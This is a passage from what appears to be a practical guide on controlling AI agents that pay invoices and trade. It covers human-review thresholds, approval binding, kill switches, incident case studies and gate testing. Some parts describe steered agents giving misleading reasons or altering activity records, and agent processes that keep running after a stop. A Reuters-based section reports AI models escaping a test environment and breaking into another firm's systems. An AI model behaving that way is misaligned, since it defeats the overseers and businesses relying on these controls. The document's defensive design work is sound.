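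A newer model would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but the payment would still need its own release condition. A recommendation to pay now doesn't establish that the invoice is genuine or that the money is there. Suppose the company's bank account holds $6,000, another $30,000 is on its way from the broker, and the agent recommends paying a $9,000 invoice today because the transfer will almost certainly arrive. The policy engine should hold the payment until the bank's records show the $30,000 as received with finality, then repeat the usual checks and send the payment. The agent can choose the order of payments in the queue, but the policy engine shouldn't include money the agent expects to arrive in the available balance.

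If every company and bank applied that rule strictly, they might all wait for one another, as the New York banks did in 1974. Norman found evidence of similar delays in the main British payment system in October 2008, just before the government rescued two large banks. Aldasoro and Desai list synchronised behaviour among the risks of widespread reliance on similar AI systems. The model o3 tended to hold back payments if there was the slightest chance of an urgent one, which suggests how such behaviour could start. A company can contribute less to these delays by keeping enough cash in reserve to pay ordinary invoices without waiting for that day's receipts. If the treasury kept a $20,000 reserve in the bank account, it would lose about $800 a year in interest at 4%.

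## Asking a human before an action becomes final

The last chance to catch a mistaken bank payment is before the bank sends it. The policy engine's rules stop many mistakes, and for some of the others, the engine can hold the payment for a person to review. But people take time, cost money and miss things, so the treasurer has to choose which payments they review.

Human review is most useful when an action is hard to reverse and whether it is correct depends on something outside the engine's records, such as whether the laptops on an invoice arrived in working order. If a rule already settles the matter, the engine should decide by itself. It should refuse a payment to an unlisted address without asking anyone, because a tired reviewer might approve it. It should also let the agent cancel an order without permission, because waiting for approval prolongs the company's exposure.

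### When a review pays for itself

Reviewing a payment is worth the cost if

*A* × *e* × *d* > *c*,

where *A* is the amount the company would lose if the payment were wrong, *e* the share of such payments that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong payments that the reviewer catches and *c* the cost of one review. Suppose that 0.1% of payments are wrong, that the treasurer catches 80% of those, and that a review takes a quarter of an hour, worth $12. The threshold is then

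$12 / (0.001 × 0.8) = $15,000.

Reviewing a $20,000 payment saves $16 on average, more than the $12 it costs, whereas reviewing a $5,000 payment saves only $4.

The error rate should count only mistakes that get past the engine's rules, and it differs between kinds of action. The table keeps the 80% and the $12 and varies the other figures, all of them hypothetical.

| Action | Share that are wrong | Lost if wrong | Threshold for review |
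|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier payment, on average | 0.1% | Full amount | $15,000 |
| Repeat payment to a known supplier | 0.02% | Full amount | $75,000 |
| First payment to a new supplier | 2% | Full amount | $750 |
| Purchase of an eligible fund | 0.1% | 1% of the amount | $1,500,000 |

The treasury's agent can buy eligible funds without asking because the mandate caps each order at $60,000. For a change to the agent's limits, *A* is the increase in the largest possible loss. A person should therefore review a higher payment cap, even though raising the cap moves no money.

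The treasury's payment tiers require approval above $10,000, which would be the right threshold if 0.15% of payments were wrong. Some caution makes sense with a new agent, because errors this rare take a long time to measure. Even if the first 1,000 payments contain no errors, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%, which would lower the right threshold to $5,000.

### What the formula leaves out

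The formula counts only average losses, so a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $200,000 is equivalent to a certain loss of $200. But losing the whole stablecoin balance could leave the company unable to pay wages. The treasurer should therefore also set an amount above which a person reviews every payment, however low the error rate seems.

Waiting for an answer can cost more than the review itself. If a 2% early-payment discount on a $15,000 invoice expires while the treasurer is on a plane, the company loses $300, 25 times the cost of the review. Having a deputy who can approve payments avoids most of these losses. Delay costs more when prices are moving, which is another reason to control fund orders with caps.

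Reviewers also catch a smaller share of errors as requests increase. Suppose a reviewer at a larger company gets ten requests a day for $20,000 each and catches 80% of the errors. If 0.1% of requests are errors, this saves $160 a day on average. The company then adds 40 requests a day for $2,000 each, and the reviewer, now rushed, catches only half the errors. The savings fall to $140 a day, although the company pays for five times as many reviews.

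Even ten requests a day may dull a reviewer's attention. If one payment in 1,000 is wrong, the reviewer sees a wrong one only about every 100 working days, and is right to approve all the others.

### What the request should contain

When the agent proposes to pay the $20,000 invoice in stablecoins, the treasurer should be able to judge the payment from one screen.

| Field | What the treasurer sees | Mistake it can reveal |
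|---|---|---|
| Action | Transfer from the stablecoin wallet, with no other effect | A token allowance that looks like a payment |
| Recipient | Supplier's name, network, full address and the date it joined the approved list | A payment to a recently changed address |
| Amount | $20,000, and 20,000 tokens | A wrong unit or currency |
| Worst-case loss | $20,000, final within minutes | A small payment that creates a large obligation |
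| Reason | Invoice number and due date, and the rule that requires approval | A duplicate or unexplained payment |
| Expiry | 16:00 today | An approval used after the facts have changed |

The policy engine should fill in these fields from its own records, and the broker can supply the worst-case loss of an options order. The agent can add its own explanation, but the screen should label it as the agent's, since a manipulated agent may give a persuasive reason for a bad payment.

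The approval request needs to state the amount in both money and units, because a treasurer could read "5,000" as dollars and approve an order for 5,000 shares. If the engine has no current price, it should hold the request instead of using a default value.

### Binding an approval to one action

An approval should cover the action on the screen and nothing else. If the treasurer's "yes" only unlocked the agent's next payment, a steered agent could show one payment and send another. The engine can prevent this as follows:

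1. It freezes the complete record of the payment and computes a digest, a short code that changes if any field changes.
2. It sends the record to an app on the treasurer's phone, which displays the fields and computes the digest again from what it displays.
3. If the treasurer approves, the phone signs the digest with a key that never leaves the phone.
4. The engine checks the signature, the digest and the expiry time, and makes sure nobody has used the approval before.
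5. It repeats the mandate and balance checks, in case of state drift, and then sends the payment and marks the approval as used.

If nobody answers a request before it expires, the engine should treat it as refused. A payment request can stay open until the end of the business day, but an order may need to expire after ten minutes and have a maximum price. The engine should also limit how often the agent can resubmit a refused request, or the treasurer may eventually approve it just to stop the messages.

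Wang and Saxena recommend sending confirmations through a channel that the agent does not control, binding them to a digest of the order, and showing a maximum loss computed by the broker. An agent that can operate the treasurer's browser can click "approve" there, and one that can read the treasurer's email can copy a confirmation code like the ones Circle sends. A separate phone is safer, as long as its notifications don't also appear on the computer that the agent uses.

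### When two people should approve

A second reviewer adds less than the first. If each catches 80% of errors independently, together they catch 96%, so the second review adds only 16 percentage points. At an error rate of 0.1%, it pays for itself above

$12 / (0.001 × 0.16) = $75,000,

which is well above the treasury's $20,000 limit on supplier payments. With the 2% error rate for new suppliers, the threshold is $3,750.

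These figures cover errors, but a second person also protects the company from a dishonest employee, a stolen phone or a caller who has fooled the first person. The treasury therefore requires both signatories for every first payment to a supplier and for every change that widens the mandate. Small first payments are included because a thief who gets a false supplier onto the list with a $500 payment can send much larger invoices later.

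The two people have to check separately. If the finance director approves because the treasurer already has, the company gets only one review. The treasurer could phone the supplier on a number already in the company's records, while the finance director uses a different device to compare the address with the one on the signed supplier form. Neither should see the other's answer before giving their own.

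### Citigroup's order of 2 May 2022

A trader at Citigroup's London securities business sent a hugely mistaken order to the market despite warnings, a final confirmation and several automatic limits. Two British regulators fined the firm a total of £61.6 million and described the case in the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024). The PRA, or Prudential Regulation Authority, is the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms.

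On the morning of a UK bank holiday, a trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The order screen accepted either a dollar value or a number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the units field, and since one unit was worth about $7,684, the basket came to $444 billion.

The trader checked only the field that normally showed the basket's value. A price feed was down that morning, so the system used a default price of minus one and the field showed minus 58 million. Apart from the sign, this was the figure the trader expected. Other fields showed the correct total.

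A pop-up window then listed 711 warnings, 18 visible at a time. Of the 711, 65 were hard blocks and the rest were soft warnings. One soft warning should have given the basket's total value, but it showed the total as unavailable because market data was missing. The trader would have had to scroll to the bottom to read it, but dismissed all the soft warnings without scrolling through the list.

| Stage | Share orders | Value |
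|---|---|---|
| The trader enters the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stop part of it | 58 | $248 billion |
| The execution system rejects more | 7 | $7 billion |
| Other controls suspend orders during execution | 242 | $163 billion |
| Orders remain free to execute | 42 | $24.6 billion |

After the hard blocks, a final window showed the Citigroup trader the basket's value, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK" to confirm it. The execution system was set to spread the sales over the day, which limited the damage. By the time the trader cancelled, about 14 minutes after the orders began to execute, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe. The mistake cost the bank $48 million.

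The last window shows that displaying the correct figure is not enough. The trader, who had just checked a field that seemed to confirm the order and had dismissed hundreds of warnings, probably saw the window as one more formality. A better confirmation would ask the approver to type the expected amount instead of clicking a button. The trader would presumably have typed 58 million, and the system could have refused the order because that amount did not match $196 billion.

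A hard block on the basket's total value would have stopped the whole order whatever the trader clicked. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a block since 2013, and its limit was $4 billion in May 2022, but the London desk had none. Because the limit was almost 70 times the intended order, it would not have stopped a basket 50 times too large. The London basket was more than 7,000 times too large. Citigroup added the same limit in London eleven days after the incident.

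According to the FCA, the trader discovered the mistake through a risk system that was separate from the faulty order screen. It showed a position of minus $800 million when it should have shown about plus $1.1 billion, and the gap was growing. Someone who approves an agent's payments should likewise have a second source to compare with the request, such as the original invoice.

### What Bybit's signers approved

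The last screen at Citigroup showed the true size of the order, whereas the screens at the crypto exchange Bybit showed a different transaction from the one the signers approved.

On 21 February 2025, Bybit staff were making a routine transfer from a "cold" wallet, whose keys stay offline. Several people had to sign the transfer. Bybit (2025) reported that an attacker masked the signing interface, gained control of the wallet, and moved more than 400,000 units of ether and a related token, worth over $1.5 billion. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea.

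According to *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* in Communications of the ACM, the signers' screens showed a legitimate transaction, and they gave their approval without checking the full details on the hardware devices that held their keys. Requiring several signatures did not help because every signer who relied on the same interface saw the same false information.

The signing device should itself show what it is about to sign, in terms a person can read, and the signers should compare that with the request. If the device shows only a string of code, they should refuse. The company can also automate some of this checking. A policy engine that allows only plain token transfers in the payment queue would refuse a transaction that changes who controls the wallet, even if every signer had approved it.

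### Confirmation steps in broker interfaces

The products that connect agents to brokers often have weaker confirmations than Citigroup's. In their study of options agents, Wang and Saxena found that only three of 26 systems require a person to approve every order in every documented configuration.

| System | Confirmation step | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| tastytrade | The agent requests a token from a trial run and submits it with the order within 60 seconds | The agent can redeem its own token, so no person need see the order |
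| Robinhood | The customer approves the order | Robinhood skips the step if the customer asks |
| schwab-mcp, an open-source server | A person approves the order | Whoever starts the server can turn the step off with a documented setting |
| Interactive Brokers, TradeStation | The customer approves every order | The customer can approve an order with unlimited loss |

A customer with a small Robinhood account may reasonably choose to skip approvals, but a broker could still require them for orders above a set amount.

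Interactive Brokers and TradeStation have the strictest rule in the table, but an attacker can still make a dangerous order look routine. If the agent leaves out the bought put in the earlier example with two puts, the customer sees an order that brings in a larger premium than the protected order would. Wang and Saxena conclude that approval here limits how often the agent acts but does not limit how much one order can lose.

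They also point out that a customer cannot check some of the agent's reasons just by reading them. If the agent justifies an order with a claim about implied volatility, the size of the price swings that an option's price implies, the customer would need a pricing model to test it. The customer also sees the order but not any hidden instruction or false data that led the agent to propose it. The worst-case loss is easier to judge, because the broker can compute it from the order and existing positions.

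### Whether human review can keep up

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together financial authorities from the largest economies, consulted in 2026 on sound practices for AI in finance. In *Response to Consultation*, Erik P reports that the FSB considers real-time human monitoring of agents' decisions impractical at scale. He agrees, but objects that the FSB still relies on human oversight and on assigning responsibility afterwards. He argues that where human oversight can't keep up with agents' decisions, controls must apply to the action itself.

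Under his proposal, a program would verify identity, provenance, consent, authorisation and liability when an action is executed, and produce a tamper-evident receipt. He compares this to withdrawing $200 from another bank's cash machine on a Saturday, which is possible because several systems check the card, the account and the link between the banks, and the banks settle with each other on Monday.

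The comparison is a good argument for automatic checks, but in his example a person has just chosen the amount and entered a PIN. When an agent pays an invoice, a person may not have chosen that payment. His five checks establish who may act and who is liable, but an authorised person or agent can still make a serious mistake. Citigroup's trader was authorised to trade, so the desk needed a limit on trade size.

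Others, such as Bank of America's chief executive, want more human involvement, with a person authorising every outgoing payment. For a household this could be cheap. Suppose confirming a payment on a phone takes ten seconds, worth about eight cents, and catches only 20% of errors. If 0.1% of payments are wrong, confirmation pays for itself on payments above roughly $400. But a company that buys data from other agents at $1 a file can't spend $12 reviewing each purchase.

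The two sides are partly talking about different tasks, because watching everything an agent does takes far more work than approving its largest final payments. Suppose a large company's agents propose 5,000 payments a day. Reviewing them all at 15 minutes each would take 1,250 hours, or more than 150 full-time staff. If 1% of the payments exceed the threshold, reviewing those takes 12.5 hours, which two people can manage in a working day. Approving the largest final payments can therefore remain practical long after the agents' activity has grown too much for people to watch it all.

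Erik P makes a similar proposal in a response he first sent to the US standards agency NIST in January 2026. An annex divides uses of agents into three tiers, and the highest, which includes large-scale finance, keeps a human in the loop for irreversible actions. In one of his examples, an assistant that reads email and can make payments opens a malicious document and attempts a wire transfer. A program outside the agent blocks the transfer because the amount requires human confirmation and nobody has given it. He would also have the program block financial and irreversible actions when it can't check an authorisation, for instance during an outage.

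Even with the fixed threshold, reviewers have more payments to check as the business grows. If they fall behind, the company can hire more reviewers, raise the threshold or improve its rules. Improving the rules is usually the best place to start. If half the requests are for rent and insurance payments that never change, the engine can match each one against a signed contract and approve it automatically, leaving reviewers more time for new suppliers and unusual amounts.

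## Stopping an agent and handling what it leaves open

After a reviewer refuses a bad payment, the agent can still propose another. If the agent has gone wrong, the company needs a kill switch, a control that immediately stops it from acting. In the treasury's switch, the policy engine refuses everything the agent proposes, and the broker disables the agent's trading key so that no order can bypass the engine. Typing "stop" into the agent's chat window is no substitute, because the model may not read the message until it finishes its current task, and even then may not obey it.

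### Triggers, and who may pull the switch

The policy engine should pull the switch by itself when it detects something that a healthy agent would rarely cause. The treasurer might start with these thresholds:

| Trigger | Threshold | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | $8,000 in a day in the brokerage account | Bad trades, or a wrong price |
| Order rate | A 21st order in one day | Runaway repetition |
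| Repeated refusals | Five in ten minutes | A loop, or a steered agent probing the limits |
| Mismatch | Agent's or engine's records differ from the broker's or wallet's for five minutes | A lost message, or a transfer that bypassed the engine |
| Missing data | No new price or balance for five minutes in trading hours | A failed feed |

Missing data calls for a partial stop. Without a current price the engine can't value a purchase, but it can still cancel an order.

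A low threshold for stopping an agent makes sense when a false alarm costs little. If an unnecessary stop takes an hour of staff time, worth $48, and a necessary one prevents a $20,000 payment to a thief, stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of theft exceeds $48 / $20,000 = 0.24%. If the stop would also forfeit a $300 early-payment discount, the threshold rises to about 1.7%.

Under the mandate, either signatory alone can stop the agent. The agent may also stop itself, but it can't lift a stop. Under FCA handbook rules, a trading venue can suspend a trader on its own initiative or at the request of a member firm, a clearing member or the regulator. It can also cancel a member's open orders if the member can't do so for technical reasons. The treasury is not a member of any exchange, so it needs its broker's emergency number.

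### What to do with orders and positions

After the switch stops new actions, the agent's open orders and positions remain. The treasurer can leave them alone or cancel the orders and close the positions, and either choice can do harm.

| Choice | When it helps | When it does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Only block new orders | Nobody knows yet what is wrong | Open orders fill; a trade in two parts stays half finished |
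| Cancel open orders | The orders may be mistaken | The cancellation removes stop-loss orders too |
| Allow only trades that reduce exposure | The company wants to get out gradually | Wrong records turn a sale into a short sale |
| Sell everything | The positions could ruin the account | The market is thin, or the alarm was false |
| Revoke all keys | A thief may have copied them | Staff need the same keys to cancel orders or sell |

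European rules use "kill functionality" only for the second choice. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), or RTS 6, applies the term to cancelling unexecuted orders. *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, describes withdrawing outstanding orders from trading venues. The term doesn't cover positions the firm already holds. RTS 6 also expects the firm to know which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order. If the treasury labels its orders with this information, it can cancel the agent's buy orders and keep the treasurer's own orders and the stop-losses.

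Selling everything is a poor automatic response to a loss that may not be real. Suppose a price feed shows a 3% fall in the Treasury-bill fund, which has a duration of 0.1 years. Yields would have to rise by about 30 percentage points to cause that, so the feed is almost certainly wrong. Because the treasury's funds involve no borrowing, a sale can usually wait an hour for a person to check, though an account with five times leverage may not be able to wait that long.

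Revoking keys does not undo transfers or token allowances that the wallet has already signed. Before destroying a key, staff should use it, or another signer's key, to clear the allowances.

### A trade stopped between its two legs

Suppose another company's agent buys 1,000 shares of one fund and is due to sell short 1,000 shares of a similar fund, both at $100 a share. The trade is a bet that the first fund will do slightly better than the second, and gains and losses from a market-wide move should roughly cancel out. The kill switch stops the agent after the purchase fills but before the short sale. The company now has $100,000 exposed to the market instead of almost nothing.

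| Response | Both funds fall 5% overnight | Both funds rise 5% overnight |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the purchase in place | $5,000 loss | $5,000 gain |
| Sell it at once across a ten-cent spread | $100 loss | $100 loss |
| Complete the short sale | About zero, before later trading costs | About zero, before later trading costs |

Blocking all orders produces the first row, which leaves the account with a position nobody chose. A rule that permits only sales of existing holdings allows the second response but blocks the third, although the short sale would reduce the account's exposure to the market. Such a rule could even permit the sale of a protective put, which would increase the possible loss. The engine should therefore keep checking the worst-case loss after each trade, as it does for ordinary orders. It should also store the two legs as one trade, with an instruction for what to do if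 only the first fills.

This happened to a real system, though the cause was an outage, not a kill switch. *AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) describes a trading agent that had sold the shares in a position but couldn't close the accompanying options because a program it needed to reach the broker had disappeared. The options stayed open for two and a half hours while the system logged 18 failed attempts. The system only buys options, so the most it could lose on them was their value. Its code never applies value caps when the agent closes an option, since a cap could trap the operator in the position.

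The treasury's own two-leg trades are safer. If the agent sells $50,000 of the corporate bond fund before buying the Treasury-bill fund, a stop between the two trades leaves the money in cash, which costs about $5.50 a day in lost interest.

### Obligations that a stop does not cancel

Suppose the treasurer stops the agent at 14:00 on a Monday. The account has the following business under way:

- **A $60,000 fund purchase, filled at 13:55.** The company owes the money on Tuesday.
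- **A $40,000 purchase order, not yet filled.** The engine asks the broker to cancel it, but it may fill first.
- **A $9,000 supplier payment in the 24-hour queue.** A signatory can cancel it, but the invoice is still due.
- **A $5,000 stablecoin transfer, signed seconds ago.** It will probably go through.
- **A redemption of 10,000 stablecoins.** The issuer has the tokens, and someone has to check that the dollars arrive.

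Stopping an agent limits what it can do next but doesn't cancel the filled purchase, which is a contract the broker and the clearing house already rely on. The FCA's handbook provides for venues to revoke trades when their own systems malfunction, but this doesn't help a customer whose agent malfunctioned. If a treasurer moved all the cash from the broker to the bank at 14:05, the $60,000 purchase could go unpaid, and the broker might then sell other holdings to cover it. The cash for unsettled trades has to stay at the broker, and one named person should take over the list.

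### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, had no written procedure for stopping a system that went wrong. On 1 August 2012, its order router built up billions of dollars in unwanted positions in about 45 minutes. These facts come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

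The router split each customer order into smaller ones and sent those to the market. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it bought or sold so that it would stop once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the code and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012 Knight's developers wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme and reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician then failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers, and no second technician checked the work.

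From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server received orders with the reused flag and began sending small orders continuously. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares.

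Senior staff at Knight saw the positions growing in an account with a $2 million limit. The firm ended with about $3.5 billion of shares bought and $3.15 billion sold short, a gross position more than 3,300 times that limit. Knight had not connected the account's limit to any control that could block an order. It also had no automatic capital limit for the firm as a whole. The monitoring screen did not display the limits or raise alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

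Knight's technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. This made things worse, because those servers then started running Power Peg too. After Knight stopped the orders, it still held the positions and lost more than $460 million on them, roughly 7% of their gross value. It also paid a $12 million penalty, according to the SEC (2013).

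The Knight case involved no language model and nobody manipulated the router, so it is not evidence of how often agents fail or whether one would work around a stop. Its lessons about controls still apply to agents. A limit has to be able to block an order, and someone must be responsible for acting on an alert. Comparing the router's orders with customers' orders would also have caught the fault, because the router was sending out far more than customers had asked for. The treasury's engine can compare payments with invoices in the same way. Staff should stop the system before they diagnose the fault. Knight made its problem worse by returning to an earlier version, and restarting can also do harm, as it did with Lobstar Wilde.

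Knight's speed is less applicable to AI agents. Its router made about 1,500 trades a second, while an agent that consults a model before each order is much slower, unless it writes a script to send the orders. But a check for duplicates would catch less with an agent, because it can change the amount or the recipient after a refusal, whereas Knight's router repeated one mechanical error.

### Selling at a 3% loss, or taking away autonomy

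Two agent designs from 2026 react to losses in opposite ways. In Steward, code that uses no language model checks the account every 30 minutes. If the day's loss has reached 3%, the code cancels open purchase orders and sells the holdings. Feng and colleagues report that this rule was never triggered in their trial, so the evidence for it comes from their historical simulation. The table compares the simulation results for purchases of shares that had recently risen, with Steward's other rules in force.

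| | With the 3% sell-off | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly return, 2015–2026 | 41% | 50% |
| Largest fall, whole period | 33% | 60% |
| Largest fall in the 2018 sell-off | 18% | 23% |
| Largest fall in the 2020 sell-off | 30% | 25% |
| Largest fall in the 2022 sell-off | 18% | 19% |
| Largest fall in the 2026 sell-off | 27% | 39% |

The rule helped a great deal overall but made the 2020 fall deeper, perhaps because it sold before rebounds. The simulated rule was also gentler than the one Steward runs. It sold at the close of a bad day and bought back at the next opening, at a cost of 0.05% per trade, so it avoided only overnight price changes. Steward's rule sells during the day, when buyers may be scarce, and nobody has measured what that would cost.

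AllPath keeps trading after a loss but limits the agent's freedom to change its strategies. Fixed code checks the strategies against market prices every 15 to 60 minutes, and each night a language model reviews the day and proposes changes to them. In autonomous mode, these changes take effect once they pass checks in code. If the account falls by more than a set fraction from its highest value, each further change from the nightly review needs a person's approval, and only a person can restore autonomous mode. Existing rules keep running, including those that trade without approval.

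Zhang ran AllPath on a paper account and on a shadow account that only mirrored the operator's real holdings. The results cover 119 changes proposed between 11 August and 2 October 2026.

| Source of the changes | Proposals | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nightly review, with human approval | 6 | 4 approved, 2 rejected |
| Nightly review, autonomous | 56 | All applied; the code checks rejected none |
| Operator's chat with the agent | 57 | 53 approved, 1 rejected, 3 replaced by newer drafts |

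Both rejected proposals from the nightly review would have had the agent buy more semiconductor shares after a rise. They passed every code check, but the operator expected the sector to fall back. The agent added 19 rules in the autonomous period, and the operator removed 11 of them after a median of eight days. This suggests that human review was still needed but came later, though Zhang notes that a removal doesn't prove a rule was wrong.

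The account never fell far enough to trigger the loss control, so AllPath's main alternative to a sell-off is untested. Human approval would delay useful changes. The operator took a median of 8.8 hours to decide on the first six proposals, and as long as 80.7 hours over a weekend, while autonomous changes took effect within about two minutes. A proposal to tighten a stop-loss in a falling market could wait until the next morning. The study covers one system for seven and a half weeks, the operator is its first author, and no real money was at risk. The two modes ran one after the other in different markets, so the results can't show which is safer.

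The designs suit different faults. Selling limits the loss from dangerous positions but turns a temporary fall into a realised loss. AllPath's method restrains an agent that is rewriting its strategies badly, but it would not have stopped a fault like Knight's, in which existing code kept trading. For the treasury, blocking purchases at an $8,000 loss and calling the treasurer seems better than either, because its funds can be left alone until the treasurer responds.

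A loss trigger would also have missed a failure in AllPath, where four strategies sat in draft status for days. Nothing monitored them and their stop-losses were inactive, but every screen showed them as normal. The operator found the problem manually. A system therefore needs a separate alarm for when a stop-loss becomes inactive.

### Kill switches and backups at US banks

Some banks that refuse outside agents are also working out how to stop their own agents. Reuters reported on the banks' controls in *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (23 November 2026), and Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents* gives the details. The banks were reacting to a July incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

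Four sources said that banks were reviewing kill switches that would disconnect a faulty agent from other systems and identify any processes it had created, because a script or second agent it had started could keep running after it stops. Banks are also studying how to detect an agent that uses an employee's credentials, since disabling the agent's own login would not stop it. They are keeping passwords and activity records out of agents' reach, so an agent cannot alter the evidence of what it did.

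Stopping an agent also stops its work. According to one source, banks are testing backup procedures for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews. For the treasury, the backup is a list of payments due in the next ten business days, so that staff can make those payments by hand.

The report relies on unnamed sources, and several details come from only one of them. Banks are reviewing or testing the controls it describes, and it gives no example of a control stopping a rogue agent. The sources said that no bank had yet been affected by a rogue agent.

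### After a mistaken transfer

Stopping an agent doesn't bring back money it has already sent. Someone should call the bank or the recipient within minutes, even before anyone understands the cause.

The company's bank can send a recall request for a payment that has already gone out. If the company reports fraud, the receiving bank may hold the money while it investigates. An overpayment to a known supplier is easier to correct, because the supplier can return it or deduct it from the next invoice.

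For a stablecoin transfer, staff should record the transaction identifier, the network, the recipient's address and the time. If the address belongs to an exchange, the exchange may be able to put a hold on the recipient's account. A freeze by the stablecoin's issuer works only while the tokens are at an address the issuer can identify as the thief's. If the thief swaps them for ether, the issuer cannot freeze the ether. The time available for a freeze can be very short, as the quick sale of Lobstar Wilde's tokens showed.

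Some issuers can also cancel frozen tokens and issue new ones to the owner, usually after a court or the police have acted, which can take months. If the agent paid an honest person by mistake, the issuer may refuse to freeze anything. The treasury should therefore record the full amount as lost until it gets the tokens back. A person should handle the recovery, because fraudsters offer to help victims for a fee, and an agent might pay it.

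Staff also have to reconcile the company's records with outside records. RTS 6 requires investment firms to compare their own logs with the records of venues, brokers and clearing firms, and to do so in real time where those firms supply real-time data. AllPath shows why an agent's log is not enough. The broker's system sent replies that looked successful but contained no order number, and AllPath recorded the orders as submitted. The orders never existed, and five rules that could each fire only once could not fire again. The treasury should match every order, payment and balance against the records of the broker, the bank and the blockchain, and check for outstanding allowances.

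### Switching the agent on again

Restarting is riskier than stopping, so it needs both signatories. The European Commission's regulation has a similar safeguard: its throttle on repeated executions keeps the system disabled until a designated person re-enables it. Before the treasury's signatories agree, they should confirm that:

- the company's records match those of the broker, bank and wallet, and someone is responsible for every unsettled item;
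- staff have replaced any key that may have leaked and ended any process the agent started;
- the engine has cancelled old approvals but kept the totals for daily and weekly limits, so that a restart doesn't create a new allowance;
- staff know the cause and have fixed more than the single case.

Knight had neglected the last condition. In October 2011 one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that system, but the SEC found that it did not ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

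The agent should start a new session with balances taken from the engine, not from its old conversations. It can begin with read access, then propose payments for a person to approve, and return to its normal limits after a week without trouble.

Sometimes staff won't find the cause of a failure, because a language model can respond differently to the same input. The signatories then have to assume that the failure could happen again. If the agent saves $500 a month and they estimate a 5% chance each month of another $20,000 loss, the expected loss is $1,000 a month. The agent should then stay off until lower caps bring the expected loss below $500 a month.

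## Testing whether the gates work

A limit can exist in the code without blocking anything. Knight's account limit had no connection to its order router, and according to the study of 26 options agents, Webull has order-size controls that its options code never calls. Staff who only read the settings could miss both faults. Before the treasury's agent moves any money, staff should try to get bad actions past every gate. A paper brokerage account and a blockchain test network are enough for most of these tests, as long as staff copy the live settings into them.

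### A test plan in nine steps

The plan starts with single limits, where a fault is easy to trace, and ends with the whole system.

| Step | Test | Expected result | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Boundaries | Propose supplier payments of $19,999.99, $20,000.00 and $20,000.01 | The engine asks a signatory about the first two amounts and refuses $20,000.01 | A signatory receives a request to approve $20,000.01 |
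| 2. Totals | Propose three payments of $2,000 within an hour | Two leave at once; the engine delays the other by 24 hours | All three leave at once |
| 3. Simultaneous requests | Send 32 copies of one approved $15,000 payment at the same moment | The supplier receives $15,000 | The supplier receives more |
| 4. Lost state | Stop the engine just after it sends a payment, then restart it | The payment still counts toward the caps, and the engine doesn't send it again | A second payment, or a daily total of zero |
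| 5. Wrong units | Submit an invoice for 20,000 yen and an order for "5,000" with no unit | The engine refuses both | It guesses the unit |
| 6. Stale prices | Freeze the price feed for six minutes in trading hours | The engine refuses purchases but still cancels orders | A purchase at the old price |
| 7. Engine unavailable | Shut down the engine while the agent is working | No order or payment goes out, and staff get an alert | Anything reaches the broker, bank or blockchain |
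| 8. Stop drill | Pull the kill switch with an order open and a payment in the queue | No new action; staff soon have a full list of open items | An action after the stop, or a missing item |
| 9. Dry run | For four weeks, let the engine judge real invoices while staff make the payments | Staff can explain every difference between the engine's decisions and their own | The engine allows a payment that staff refused, or blocks many good ones |

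Programmers test on and near a limit because a small mistake, such as writing "at least" for "more than", shows up only there. *AdaT²* (2026) applies this method to agents that talk with customers. In one of its examples, a bank's agent may raise a customer's cash-machine limit only once in 24 hours, so the tests should include a second request just before the 24 hours are up and another just after. The treasury's rolling caps need the same tests. Staff should run them with all the rules loaded, because rules can interact. In Wang's design for agents that spend money, an action passes if any active policy allows it, so a forgotten loose policy would override a strict new one.

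*KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) tests how a gateway handles simultaneous requests and lost replies. The gateway accepts a signed permission for one exact action and lets the agent use it once. In 6,560 attempts to use 82 permissions, exactly one attempt per permission succeeded. When 32 calls presented the same permission at once, the simulated target made one change. A retry after a lost reply sent nothing further.

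He and Yu did not test crashes, but they list five moments at which a crash would leave the gateway's records incomplete:

- after it has used up the permission;
- after it has obtained the credential;
- after it has authorised sending;
- after the request has reached the target;
- after the reply has arrived, but before the gateway has saved it.

The treasury's staff should stop the engine at each of these moments. They should also submit one invoice twice under different request numbers, because KedgeFlow treats two permissions as two actions even if both are for the same payment.

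Restarts need a separate test because an agent can lose track of earlier transactions in a new session, as Lobstar Wilde did. Staff can start a new session with old notes and give the agent an invoice the company has already paid. The engine should block the duplicate payment whatever the notes contain.

A wrong unit can disable a limit without any error message. Zhang reports that one strategy in AllPath capped a position at 12, meaning 12%, but the system stored weights as decimals, such as 0.2 for 20%, so the cap never blocked anything. Price tests should also include NaN ("not a number") values. In most programming languages, checking whether NaN exceeds $60,000 returns false, so a carelessly written cap would let the order through. A price feed once sent AllPath a NaN, and its code caught it.

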